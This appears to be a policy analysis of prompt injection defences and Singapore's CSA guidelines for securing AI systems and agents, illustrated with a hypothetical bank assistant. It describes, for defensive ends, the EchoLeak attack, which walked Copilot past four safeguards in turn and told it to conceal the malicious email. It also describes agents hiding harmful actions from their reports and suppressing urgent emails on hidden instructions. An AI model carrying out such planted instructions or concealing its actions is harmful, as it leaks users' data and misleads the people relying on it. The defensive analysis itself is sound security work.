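The argument leaves open the possibility that a model could learn the distinction so well that attacks almost never succeed, even though its architecture does not enforce it. David C says only that the problem "may never" go away. The disagreement is about whether "almost never" is good enough. A parameterised query blocks SQL injection every time, whereas an attacker facing a model that resists 99.9% of prompt injections can reword the text and send it a few thousand times. Filters that look for known phrases are particularly weak, because there are endless ways to rephrase an instruction. According to The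 Decoder, OpenAI has also conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The system may be secure even if the model remains vulnerable. David C, like OWASP, mainly recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do. One simple rule is to give a model processing a party's text only that party's privileges. The bank's assistant could then do only what the applicant could do while reading the applicant's upload, so a successful injection would gain the attacker very little.

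Some experimental evidence supports this approach. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a preprint by Peters-Gill and colleagues on a design-based safeguard for agents that pass work to one another. No attack succeeded on one benchmark. On another, the agents' average task success was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards applied to each agent separately.

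Containment also leaves some attacks possible, because an injection can misuse a permission that the task requires. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario in which a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. Text hidden in a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An agent that manages email needs permission to do both. The bank could stop its assistant from emailing files to strangers, but a poor summary of a loan file would be harder to prevent.

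### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal information from it by sending a single email. Reddy and Gujral's case study sets out how the attack got past four defences in turn:

- **The injection filter.** Microsoft used a classifier to detect malicious instructions. The researchers worded theirs as a normal business request to the human recipient, and the classifier missed it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
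- **The link filter.** The instructions made Copilot put sensitive details into a web address in its answer. Microsoft removed ordinary links from answers, but not a format that lists the address separately at the end.
- **The need for a click.** The researchers made the address that of an image, which the employee's software fetched automatically. The request for the image carried the data with it.
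- **The list of approved sites.** The software refused to load images from unknown sites, so the researchers sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list.

The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. The attack exposed anything Copilot could read on the employee's behalf, including internal files and messages.

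Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, without customers having to do anything, and public disclosure followed on 11 June. EchoLeak had been demonstrated in a deployed product, but Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against real victims. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes included stripping the unusual links and embedded images from incoming external content and adding options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. These measures keep malicious material away from the model or block routes by which data could leave. They don't make the model better at telling instructions from data, which is consistent with David C's view that the practical remedies lie mostly outside the model.

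Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from a production AI system. But the software developer Simon Willison describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He says these attacks all combine private data, malicious text and a way to send the data out, the three conditions OWASP lists.

Criminals have since begun to try indirect injection. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026).

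### How often injection succeeds

In a large public contest with prize money for successful attacks on agents, Dziemian and colleagues gave 464 participants 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked across 21 of the scenarios and several model families.

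Participants knew the exact action they had to trigger and could see the preceding conversation, which a real attacker usually could not. The researchers therefore treat the results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. However, participants kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, so they showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

The contest used models from 2025. Developers' own tests of newer models, as reported by VentureBeat, The Decoder and Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, give the following results for models released in 2026:

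| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt; 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, per attempt | 31.5% without safeguards; 0.5% with them |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
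| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

Attacks are succeeding less often. On the Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, calls that model the company's most robust yet on the same external benchmark. Those evaluations include a classifier that can pass a request to an older model, so they measure the whole product as customers use it.

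The rows are not comparable, however, because results depend heavily on the setting and also on the choice of attacks. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI tested its earlier GPT-5.5 on connectors to other services, using attacks it already knew. GPT-6 Sol's failure rate was 2.87% on indirect injection and 0.01% on direct injection, which is a concern for agents that mostly process other people's documents.

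A single-attempt rate is also a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without targeting anyone in particular. If attempts were independent, a 0.5% success rate would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 tries. Real attempts are not independent, however. At 17.8% per attempt, at least one success in 200 independent tries against Opus 4.6 would have been almost certain, but the measured figure was 78.6%, presumably because some scenarios were much harder than others. A bank should therefore ask a supplier for success rates over many attempts, in a setting like its own.

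Organisations that choose older or cheaper models face higher risks. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes several such models, found that an average of 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised according to a language model judge, and 15.4% according to a rule-based check. The attacks also made the agents worse at their assigned tasks, with GPT-4o-mini's completion score falling from 77.5% to 62.6%.

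### Denial of service and runaway cost

Attackers need far fewer requests to overload a language model than to overload an ordinary website, because the computation per request depends on the length of the input and output. Suppose the bank pays $10 per million output tokens. A 500-token answer costs half a cent, but a question designed to provoke 50,000 tokens of reasoning costs 50 cents, and 10,000 such questions cost $5,000. Indirect injection can have a similar effect if a document makes an agent repeat a search or call a tool in a loop.

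Limits on tokens, tool calls and spending keep the bill down. But if an attacker uses up a shared budget, the staff lose access too, so separate limits for each user are safer than one limit for the whole bank.

### Which attacks governments name

Singaporean, British, American and EU texts all cover inputs designed to make a model fail, but they differ in how explicitly they name prompt injection. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, does not mention it. The article's wording on inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" is probably broad enough to include prompt injection, although it fits evasion attacks better than attacks in which an agent competently carries out an attacker's instructions.

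| Text | Attacks through inputs | Attacks on data and models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore: CSA's Guidelines and their supplements | Evasion; prompt injection | Data poisoning; inference about training data; model extraction |
| UK: code of practice on AI cybersecurity (2025) | Inputs crafted to cause errors; indirect prompt injection | Data poisoning; membership inference; reconstruction of training data |
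| US: NIST's taxonomy | Evasion; direct and indirect prompt injection; jailbreaking; inputs that exhaust computing power | Poisoning; supply-chain attacks; membership inference; model extraction |
| EU: AI Act, Article 15 | Adversarial examples, or evasion | Poisoning of data and pre-trained components; attacks on confidentiality |

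## Singapore's Guidelines and Companion Guide

CSA, founded in 2015, oversees Singapore's cybersecurity and helps protect the computer systems that essential services depend on. It is part of the Prime Minister's Office, and the Ministry of Digital Development and Information manages it. According to its launch statement, *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), CSA wrote the documents because attackers can manipulate AI systems and because adopting AI can worsen risks an organisation already faces, such as data breaches. CSA therefore wants AI to be "secure by design and secure by default", meaning that protection is built in from the start and the standard settings are safe.

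CSA released drafts for comment on 31 July 2024 in *Public Consultation on Securing AI Systems* (2024). It received 28 submissions by the 15 September deadline from AI and technology companies, cybersecurity firms and professional associations, and published the final versions on 15 October. CSA says the comments made its advice clearer and brought it closer to international standards. In describing the respondents, CSA does not mention banks, hospitals or other organisations that mostly buy AI, although these make up much of the intended audience. Companies that sell AI or security products may therefore have had more influence on the text than the organisations that have to apply it.

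Much of the content comes from earlier work, including joint British and American guidelines for AI developers, NIST's risk management framework, MITRE's ATLAS and an OWASP list of the main risks to machine learning. The UK Government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* in turn lists both Singaporean documents among its references.

Both documents are voluntary and are written for system owners. CSA intended the Guidelines to provide "evergreen principles" and put the practical measures, which go out of date faster, in the Companion Guide.

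### The four steps

CSA recommends that owners start with a risk assessment, because no single set of measures suits every use of AI. Its method has four steps:

1. **Assess the risks.** The owner can use its existing risk framework, as long as the assessment covers attacks on the AI system. CSA also points to its own guides on threat modelling and on assessing risks to critical infrastructure.
2. **Prioritise.** The owner ranks the risks by their level, their impact and the resources available to deal with them.
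3. **Implement controls.** The owner chooses measures, for example from the Companion Guide, and applies them across the system's life.
4. **Evaluate the residual risk.** The owner looks at the risk that remains and decides whether to accept it or do more.

CSA does not impose a scoring formula. One common approach is to multiply the chance of an event by the loss it would cause. With invented figures, the bank's assessment of its loan assistant might look like this:

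| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions make the assistant leak loan files | 10% | S$2 million | S$200,000 |
| Poisoned training files make it approve bad collateral | 1% | S$5 million | S$50,000 |
| An attacker provokes very long answers to run up the bill | 50% | S$20,000 | S$10,000 |

The leak ranks first by expected loss. Having the document store check each employee's rights before releasing a file would cost S$30,000 a year. If this cuts the chance of a leak to 2%, the expected loss falls to S$40,000. A manager must then accept this residual risk or reduce it further. The runaway bill ranks last, but a spending cap takes an afternoon to set up, so the bank may as well do that immediately.

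Whether to guard against poisoning is harder to decide. Suppose that checking the source of every training file would cost S$40,000 a year and halve the risk. If the chance of poisoning is 1%, the check saves S$25,000, so the bank would probably accept the risk. If the chance is 4%, the same check saves S$100,000 and is clearly worth it. The bank has little basis for choosing between these estimates because few cases of poisoning have been documented outside the laboratory. Following the four steps doesn't improve the bank's guess, but it does put the guess in writing so that someone can challenge it later.

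### When to repeat the assessment

CSA advises reassessing AI systems more often than ordinary software because AI learns. The advice is sound, but the reason needs some refinement. A language model's weights do not change while it answers questions, so the bank's assistant stays the same until someone retrains or replaces it. The risk can still change, because the supplier may put a new model behind the same interface or a researcher may publish a jailbreak that works on the current one. Ordinary software has similar problems, but its developers can usually trace what an update changed, whereas a new model may behave differently on inputs that nobody thought to test.

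CSA sets no interval for repeating assessments, but suggests continuous monitoring and a "strong feedback loop" between them. Reviewing only on a fixed schedule would work poorly. If the bank reviews its assistant every January and lets it send emails from March, the assessment will be wrong for ten months, because a hijacked assistant could now send files out of the bank. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's note on CSA's later supplement about AI agents, advises organisations to re-evaluate their controls periodically and after significant system changes. This advice also makes sense for systems that are not agents.

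### The fourteen guidelines

The Guidelines follow the five stages of an AI system's life cycle. CSA links some of the measures to particular attacks. For the others, the last column lists the attacks that each measure would most directly hinder.

| Guideline | What CSA wants owners to do | Attacks it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning and design** | | |
| 1.1 Raise awareness and competency | Train developers, system owners and senior leaders in AI's security risks | Any attack that relies on staff mistakes, such as choosing an unsafe model |
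| 1.2 Conduct security risk assessments | Model the threats to the whole system, using recognised standards | All; the assessment decides which come first |
| **Development** | | |
| 2.1 Secure the supply chain | Assess and monitor data, models, libraries and connections to outside services | Data poisoning, backdoors, malware in model files |
| 2.2 Weigh security when selecting a model | Consider complexity, explainability and the sensitivity of the training data | Manipulated inputs, membership inference |
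| 2.3 Identify, track and protect assets | Authenticate, secure and keep versions of models, data, prompts, logs and assessments | Theft and unnoticed tampering |
| 2.4 Secure the development environment | Control access, keep logs, separate environments and use safe default settings | Poisoning by an intruder, theft of data or weights |
| **Deployment** | | |
| 3.1 Secure the deployment environment | Apply the same measures to the live system, and add firewalls | Intrusion, theft of weights |
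| 3.2 Establish incident procedures | Plan how to respond, whom to alert and how to repair the damage | Any attack that succeeds |
| 3.3 Release responsibly | Release a system only after effective security checks | Evasion, jailbreaks and leaks that testing can reveal |
| **Operations and maintenance** | | |
| 4.1 Monitor inputs | Log queries, prompts and requests | Evasion, prompt injection, model extraction |
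| 4.2 Monitor outputs and behaviour | Look for anomalies | Intrusion, a backdoor that someone has triggered |
| 4.3 Make updates secure by design | Manage the risks of each change to the model or its data | Poisoning through retraining |
| 4.4 Establish vulnerability disclosure | Give users a way to report problems | Attacks that monitoring has missed |
| **End of life** | | |
| 5.1 Dispose of data and models properly | Destroy both securely, following relevant standards or regulations | Recovery of confidential data from discarded copies |

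Most of this guidance would be familiar to anyone who secures ordinary software. The main exceptions are the choice of model in 2.2 and the attention to continuous learning in 4.3. CSA intends the overlap, since it treats AI as a type of software and warns that hardening only the model is insufficient. For example, a thief who wants the bank's model weights will probably try a stolen password before trying to extract the model through queries, and ordinary access controls are the right defence against a stolen password.

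The ordinary measures are much less effective against prompt injection. None of the 14 guidelines uses the term, but it appears in an annex that reproduces MITRE's ATLAS matrix, under four headings including initial access and privilege escalation. In the guidelines, CSA says that language models can be vulnerable to "input manipulation attacks" and suggests that owners "may wish to" monitor and log inputs. Logging cannot prevent an injection unless someone is watching the log or software acts on it.

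OWASP and David C consider it more effective to limit what a misled model can do. The guidelines on development and deployment call for access controls to protect the infrastructure around the model, but none specifically recommends restricting the model's own permissions. CSA does recommend "least privileges", which means giving each user or program only the access its work requires, but only in the annex, as an example of traditional good practice. This may have seemed enough in 2024, when many owners were considering chatbots that only produced text, but the omission matters more for an assistant that can open customer records.

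Another difficulty is that a system owner often controls only part of the system. The EchoLeak attack, for instance, got past Microsoft's filters. A bank using Copilot could have followed all four guidelines on operations without being able to inspect or fix those filters. It could still have limited which files Copilot could read, asked Microsoft how it tests for injection, and planned how to switch the product off. For bought systems, much of the value of the Guidelines therefore comes from what the owner demands from its supplier before signing the contract.

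### From a principle to a control

The Companion Guide lists measures that system owners can use to carry out the Guidelines. CSA worked on it with AI and cybersecurity practitioners and drew on industry and academic practice. According to Baker McKenzie, the 2024 draft arranged the controls in checklists for each stage of a system's life, with a walkthrough and implementation examples.

For example, the broad principle in Guideline 2.1, on the supply chain, is that owners should assess and monitor the risks of external components. The Guideline suggests bills of materials, code checking and comparison with databases of known vulnerabilities. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a client note on the final documents, lists further measures from the Companion Guide, including integrity checks, secure coding, regular vulnerability scans and the use of trusted providers.

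The system owner answers for all of these, but different people have to carry them out. CSA aims the documents at organisational leaders, business owners, and AI and cybersecurity practitioners. A bank might divide the supply-chain work among them like this:

| Measure | What the bank does | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Use trusted providers | Checks a model supplier's security record before buying | Business owner, with advice from the cybersecurity team |
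| Verify integrity | Compares each model file's digital fingerprint with the one the supplier published | AI engineers |
| Code securely | Reviews the program that connects the assistant to the document store | AI engineers |
| Scan for vulnerabilities | Checks installed libraries against lists of known flaws | Cybersecurity team |
| Keep a bill of materials | Obtains a list of components from the supplier and updates it after each change | Business owner and AI engineers |

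The last two rows would have mattered most if the bank had used one of the PyTorch Lightning versions that attackers compromised in April 2026. With a current bill of materials, the cybersecurity team could have identified the affected systems in minutes, whereas a scan would have detected the bad versions only after someone had added them to the list of known flaws.

Baker McKenzie reports that each control in the Companion Guide can be used independently, so an organisation can choose those that fit its needs. This suits a small company that can afford only a few. But some controls are of little use alone. For example, engineers can check a file's fingerprint only if someone has recorded the fingerprint of the approved version, which is part of tracking assets under guideline 2.3. An owner who chooses controls one at a time could easily miss this dependency.

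### Updates since 2024

CSA described both documents, published in October 2024, as "living resources" and promised to update them. In June 2026 it added new material in a separate document, the Addendum, rather than in either of these. The Addendum's web page still directs readers to the October 2024 versions and mentions no revision of either.

Parts of the 2024 text are out of date, although the Companion Guide was supposed to be the part that stayed current. The ATLAS matrix in the annex has 14 headings, whereas MITRE's current version has 16 and changes monthly. CSA mitigates this by telling owners to keep consulting ATLAS and similar resources, so a diligent reader would find the newer attacks. The principles have dated less than the annex, which supports CSA's decision to keep them separate from technical detail.

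### Principles without prescribed controls

CSA says it left out prescriptive controls because uses of AI are so diverse and the field is still developing. The bank's systems show how different uses need different controls. Adversarial training could help a fraud classifier resist altered applications, but requiring it would make little sense for an assistant whose main problem is hidden instructions in documents. A filter for hidden instructions would be useless for a classifier whose only inputs are two numbers.

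Research on data poisoning supports the second reason. If CSA had capped the suspect share of training data at 0.1% in 2024, the limit might have looked strict, but the results of Souly and colleagues a year later would have shown that it was nearly useless. Organisations would have spent money meeting the limit, and some would then have stopped looking for poisoned data.

One objection is that a recommendation to "consider" a measure gives an auditor nothing to check. In Guideline 2.1, for example, CSA tells owners to "consider evaluating" the components in their supply chain. A bank that keeps a full bill of materials and checks it every week has done this, but so has a bank that discusses the idea at a meeting and drops it. Some of the wording is firmer. CSA also tells owners to ensure that suppliers follow security policies and recognised standards, but it adds the alternative that "risks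 are otherwise appropriately managed", and the owner decides what is appropriate.

This vagueness causes practical problems. A security team that wants money for a control cannot tell the board that the Guidelines require it. A customer learns little about a product from its supplier's claim to follow CSA's Guidelines. Even a contract that makes the Guidelines binding may add little, because a supplier could argue that it complied by considering a measure and rejecting it.

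Voluntary guidance can still be specific. The UK Government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* is also voluntary, yet it "sets out cyber security requirements" for the life of an AI system. If an organisation chooses to adopt such a code, outsiders can check whether the organisation follows it.

CSA's four steps should produce a risk assessment, a ranking, a list of controls and a decision about the residual risk. An auditor can check whether these records cover the training data and the supplier, and who accepted the residual risk. These checks mainly test the paperwork, so the bank in the earlier example could document its 1% estimate for poisoning perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of four.

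The diversity of AI systems is a good reason not to prescribe particular filters or numerical limits, but it is a weaker reason to prescribe nothing, because almost any owner needs to know which models it runs, where they came from and who can change them. CSA has already co-sealed firmer advice on part of this, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's (2025) guidance on AI supply chains, which tells organisations to "require and maintain" bills of materials for both AI and software. That guidance is not binding either, but an auditor can ask to see the bill of materials.

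For measures that do depend on the system, CSA could ask owners to record why they rejected a control. The bank could still skip adversarial training for its loan assistant, and a one-sentence explanation would be enough. If it also chose not to check who could edit its training files, it would have to record a reason for that too, and an auditor could judge whether the reason was sound.

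## Singapore's method for AI agents

The 2024 Guidelines from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) do little to limit what a misled model can do, which matters more once the model can take actions. The Addendum of 17 June 2026 addresses this problem for AI agents. CSA developed it with industry, government and international partners after a public consultation from 22 October to 31 December 2025. Like the documents it supplements, it is voluntary. Owners still assess, rank, treat and re-evaluate their risks, but they begin by identifying what the agent can do and mapping its workflow.

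### Risk by capability

CSA sorts an agent's capabilities into three groups. Cognitive capabilities are reasoning, planning and choosing tools. Interaction capabilities let the agent deal with people and outside services, for example by browsing the internet or making a purchase. Operational capabilities let it run code, change files or manage other systems. CSA has two main concerns about all of them: rogue actions, meaning harmful things the agent does whether or not an attacker is behind them, and the disclosure of sensitive data. For the bank's loan assistant, they might look like this:

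| Capability | Rogue action | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive:** planning how to clear a backlog | Rejects every incomplete application because that is quickest | Carries one customer's details into another customer's case |
| **Interaction:** sending email | Promises a customer a rate that nobody approved | Sends a loan file to an outside address |
| **Operational:** managing files | Deletes originals along with duplicates | Copies restricted files into a shared folder |

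An owner can fill in such a table without knowing how an attacker would get in. The table also shows the easiest control, which is to remove capabilities the agent doesn't need.

The worst risks come from combinations of capabilities, as OWASP's three conditions for a leak show, so a list of individual capabilities can miss them. The owner also needs to know how the capabilities connect, which depends largely on how much freedom the agent has to choose its next step.

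### Four levels of autonomy

For this, CSA uses a scale from the American chip company NVIDIA:

| Level | Who chooses the next step | The bank's assistant at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody; one request produces one model response | Rewrites a paragraph that an employee pastes in |
| 1 | The developers, who fix the order of steps in advance | Always retrieves the loan file, summarises it and drafts a recommendation |
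| 2 | The model, but only among routes the developers have laid out | Sends a file to either the quick review or the full review |
| 3 | The model, which may call any tool in any order and repeat steps | Receives a goal, such as "resolve this application", and works out the rest |

The scale measures how hard a system's behaviour is to predict, not how much harm the system can do. To judge a system's risk, an owner therefore needs to consider both its level and its capabilities. For example, a level 3 agent that can only search public websites may be less dangerous than a level 1 system that can transfer money.

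### Taint tracing

Taint tracing means marking untrusted data and following everything it can reach. The owner draws the workflow as a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each point in $V$ is a step, such as a model call, a tool or a data store. An arrow runs from one step to another if the later step can read something that the earlier one produces. If $U$ is the set of untrusted sources, the tainted steps are

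$$T = \{\,v \in V : \text{a path of arrows leads from some } u \in U \text{ to } v\,\}$$

The untrusted sources count as tainted too. The owner marks every step that an untrusted source feeds directly, then every step that those feed, and so on until there is nothing new to mark. Each arrow needs checking only once, so a computer can do this almost instantly even for a very large system. The owner then looks for tainted steps that could do damage, such as sending email or approving a loan. A step is tainted if an outsider could influence it, even if it has never received anything malicious.

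At level 1, taint is easy to trace on the diagram. Suppose the assistant takes an employee's question, looks up the lending rules, retrieves the applicant's file, summarises it and drafts a recommendation. The file is untrusted because the applicant supplied it, so the retrieval, summary and recommendation are tainted. The first two steps are clean.

At level 2 the diagram has branches. If the model chooses between two routes ten times in a row, there are 1,024 paths through the system. The owner doesn't have to list them all, only to mark every step that untrusted data could reach by any route. This is cautious because it includes routes the model hardly ever takes. Steps before the point where untrusted data enters stay unmarked unless an arrow leads back to them.

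At level 3, arrows lead back to earlier steps. Suppose the agent has six tools, and each tool's result returns to the model, which then chooses another tool. Ten calls could follow more than 60 million different sequences, but the graph needs only 12 arrows, one from the model to each tool and one back. If one of the tools is a web search, untrusted text can travel from the search to the model and then to any tool, so a single untrusted source taints the whole system.

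This answer is correct but doesn't help the owner decide where to put controls. Tracing data while the agent runs is more precise. If the agent opens its first outside web page on the fourth call, the first three calls were clean, and software could require human approval only from the fourth call on. Long-term memory reduces this advantage, because notes the agent saves after reading the page will taint the next run from the start.

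The other option is to remove an arrow from the diagram by blocking the flow of untrusted text it represents. The bank could reduce an applicant's payslip to a single income figure and have ordinary code reject anything that isn't a plausible number. The figure may still be false, but it cannot contain an instruction. Filtering text for malicious instructions doesn't remove the arrow, because any instruction the filter misses still reaches the model. If the system's owner marks filtered text as clean, the diagram will make the system look safer than it is.

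### Onboarder: a severe risk that becomes rare

CSA applies the method to Onboarder, an example in which a bank uses several agents to take on new clients. Onboarding usually means checking identity documents against other records and deciding whether to open an account. One step retrieves stored material for the agents, and CSA treats this material as tainted. If someone plants false or malicious text in the store, every agent that relies on the retrieved material may act on that text.

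In a simplified version, one agent extracts details from the client's documents and saves them to a store. Another retrieves related material from the store and checks the client against it. A third recommends whether to open the account, and a tool then opens it. Because the documents come from outside, every step is tainted. If the bank makes the retrieval step read only from its own rulebook, which clients cannot edit, retrieval becomes clean. The recommendation is still tainted because the extracted details reach it by another route, and the bank would need a separate control for that route.

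CSA scores each risk by multiplying its impact by its likelihood, before and after controls:

| Risk | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned retrieval | Severe (4) × Possible (3): medium-high | Severe × Rare: low |
| Overload | High | Medium |

If Rare counts as 1, the lowest value on the usual five-point scale, the score for poisoned retrieval falls from 12 to 4. The impact does not change, so the entire improvement depends on the judgement that the controls make the attack rare. If they made it only one step less likely, the score would be 8.

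To justify the lower figure, the controls would have to stop about 94% of the planted documents that would otherwise have worked. This assumes that "possible" means a 30% chance in a year and "rare" means 2%, and that attackers plant 200 documents a year, each with the same independent chance of success. That chance would have to fall from about 0.18% to 0.01%. A filter might achieve this against familiar attacks but perhaps not against reworded ones, so the bank would need test results from its own system before relying on it.

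Restricting who can write to the store is a better reason to expect a large fall in likelihood. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al., 2024) planted five malicious texts for each targeted question in a collection of millions, and got the answer it wanted about 90% of the time. Since an attacker with write access needs so few documents, the likelihood depends mostly on how many people have that access. A rating of "possible" may be too low if any client can add to the store, while "rare" is easier to defend if only three employees can and the bank reviews what they add. An auditor can also check the list of people with access with much less work than it takes to test a claim that a filter makes attacks rare.

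The bank could also reduce the impact, for example by requiring an employee's approval before the agents can open an account with a high transfer limit. This would be worth doing even if the likelihood estimate were sound, because a bank would want a second barrier against a severe event whose probability is uncertain.

The smaller change for overload seems realistic. A bank that accepts applications from the public has to process them, so an attacker can submit plausible ones up to the bank's limit. Limits keep the system from collapsing, but an attacker can still slow it somewhat.

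ScamSeer, another of CSA's examples, is a level 2 system that detects scams. It has to examine text written by scammers, so the bank cannot keep hostile text out by restricting the source, which is the strongest control for Onboarder's retrieval step. But a level 2 system has a fixed set of routes, so its owner can find every place where tainted text could lead to a serious action, such as freezing a customer's account, and put a check there. If the developers turned ScamSeer into a level 3 agent that could choose its own tools and go back to earlier steps, tainted text could lead to a serious action from nearly any step.

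### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Some researchers have tried to make highly autonomous agents traceable by changing how they are built. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It separates the model that decides what to do from the model that reads untrusted material. Suppose an employee asks the bank's assistant to find an applicant's email address in her loan file and send her a form. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

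1. A "privileged" model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program: open the file, extract the address, send the form.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the file and returns the address.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against the bank's policy, for example that forms go only to addresses in the customer database. If the check fails, it blocks the call or asks the employee.

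Hidden instructions in the document might make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but they cannot add a step to the program, because the planner, the model that wrote the program, never received them. CaMeL removes the arrow from the document to the planner in the graph. The address is still tainted, and the policy check is meant to handle that.

On AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace messaging, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. These drawbacks are modest for a bank if the alternative is an agent that strangers can direct, but they may not be for a small firm that wants an agent to handle miscellaneous office work.

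CaMeL has particular trouble with tasks in which the next step depends on text that the agent has not yet read. If an employee tells the assistant to do whatever the branch manager's latest email asks, the privileged model cannot write the program in advance. Attackers also want the agent to follow instructions it finds in emails, so a design that blocks this in general will block some legitimate requests. Like other forms of containment, CaMeL cannot prevent a misleading summary. Somebody at the bank also has to write the policies, and if these are too strict, employees will face so many approval requests that they may stop reading them.

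*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Each design gives up a different amount of flexibility. In the most restrictive, the model picks an action from a fixed menu and does not receive the result. In "plan-then-execute", the agent fixes its list of steps before it reads anything untrusted, so an injection can change the contents of a planned email but cannot cause an extra one to be sent. In "map-reduce", a separate model call reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no. Map-reduce would suit the bank's onboarding system, because a forged document could spoil the check on one client without affecting the others.

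The researchers worked through ten example applications but did not measure how many tasks each design would prevent an agent from completing. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and recommend building agents for specific purposes.

All these designs move an agent down NVIDIA's scale, at least for one request. The agent plans freely at the start, and then the plan becomes a fixed or branching workflow that the owner can trace. The designs therefore help most with agents to which the owner would otherwise find CSA's method hardest to apply.

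Usually, though, only the developer can make such a change. In October 2025, two days after the consultation on the Addendum opened, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, published a discussion paper on agents. They argued that conventional controls are necessary but insufficient, and that developers, vendors, enterprises, users, regulators and researchers share responsibility for security. Sharing responsibility this way is sensible, but CSA addresses the Addendum to system owners. An owner can restrict an agent's access to files without a supplier's help. To separate the planner from the reader, it needs a supplier that will rebuild the product or already offers one built this way.

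### What businesses objected to

The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, whose members represent nearly 650 companies, broadly welcomed the draft. In its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025), the chamber praised the case studies and the addition of taint tracing, but asked how companies could find tainted flows without "entirely new, resource-intensive systems". It wanted CSA to help companies decide which data to trust and which steps are critical, since the answers vary with industry and company size. It also asked how important these controls are relative to a company's other security measures.

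The cost depends on which kind of tracing a company does. Drawing the workflow at the design stage requires people who know the system and perhaps a few days of their time, but no new software. Tracing each piece of data while the agent runs is far more expensive, because every tool and store has to record where its data came from. CrowdStrike told CSA that taint tracing depends on rich and timely telemetry (continuous records of what systems are doing) and suggested that owners combine these records in a single data layer. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest here, but its point about telemetry is true of run-time tracing.

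The method published by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) begins with workflow mapping, which is cheaper than run-time tracing. CSA says the Addendum helps owners map their workflows and identify where attackers could exploit them, with examples at different levels of autonomy. A small company with a level 1 system can do this on a whiteboard. The Chamber's objection is strongest for level 3 agents, because a whiteboard map marks everything as tainted and the company must either pay for run-time tracing or accept a less flexible agent.

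AmChamSG suggested building on what companies already have, such as their systems for classifying data. This would save work, but most classification schemes record how sensitive data is, while taint tracing depends on who could have written it. A bank may reasonably trust a public interest-rate table on the central bank's website, but a loan applicant's file is untrusted even though it is highly confidential. A company would therefore have to add a second label, for trust, to its existing scheme.

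The Chamber's other main objection concerned human oversight. The draft called for "adequate" oversight to counter a threat OWASP calls "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", in which an attacker or a busy agent produces more decisions than a reviewer can properly consider. The Chamber asked what would be adequate for irreversible decisions, and how people could oversee agents that act much faster than humans. It suggested regular penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system, especially after a new version is released.

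"Adequate" oversight needs a definition because an agent can act faster than a person can review its actions. If an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a careful review takes 30 seconds, reviewing everything would occupy five people full-time. A single reviewer would have six seconds per action and would soon be approving everything. If only 2% of the actions are irreversible, reviewing just those would take six minutes an hour. Oversight is therefore more likely to be adequate if the owner first decides which actions need review.

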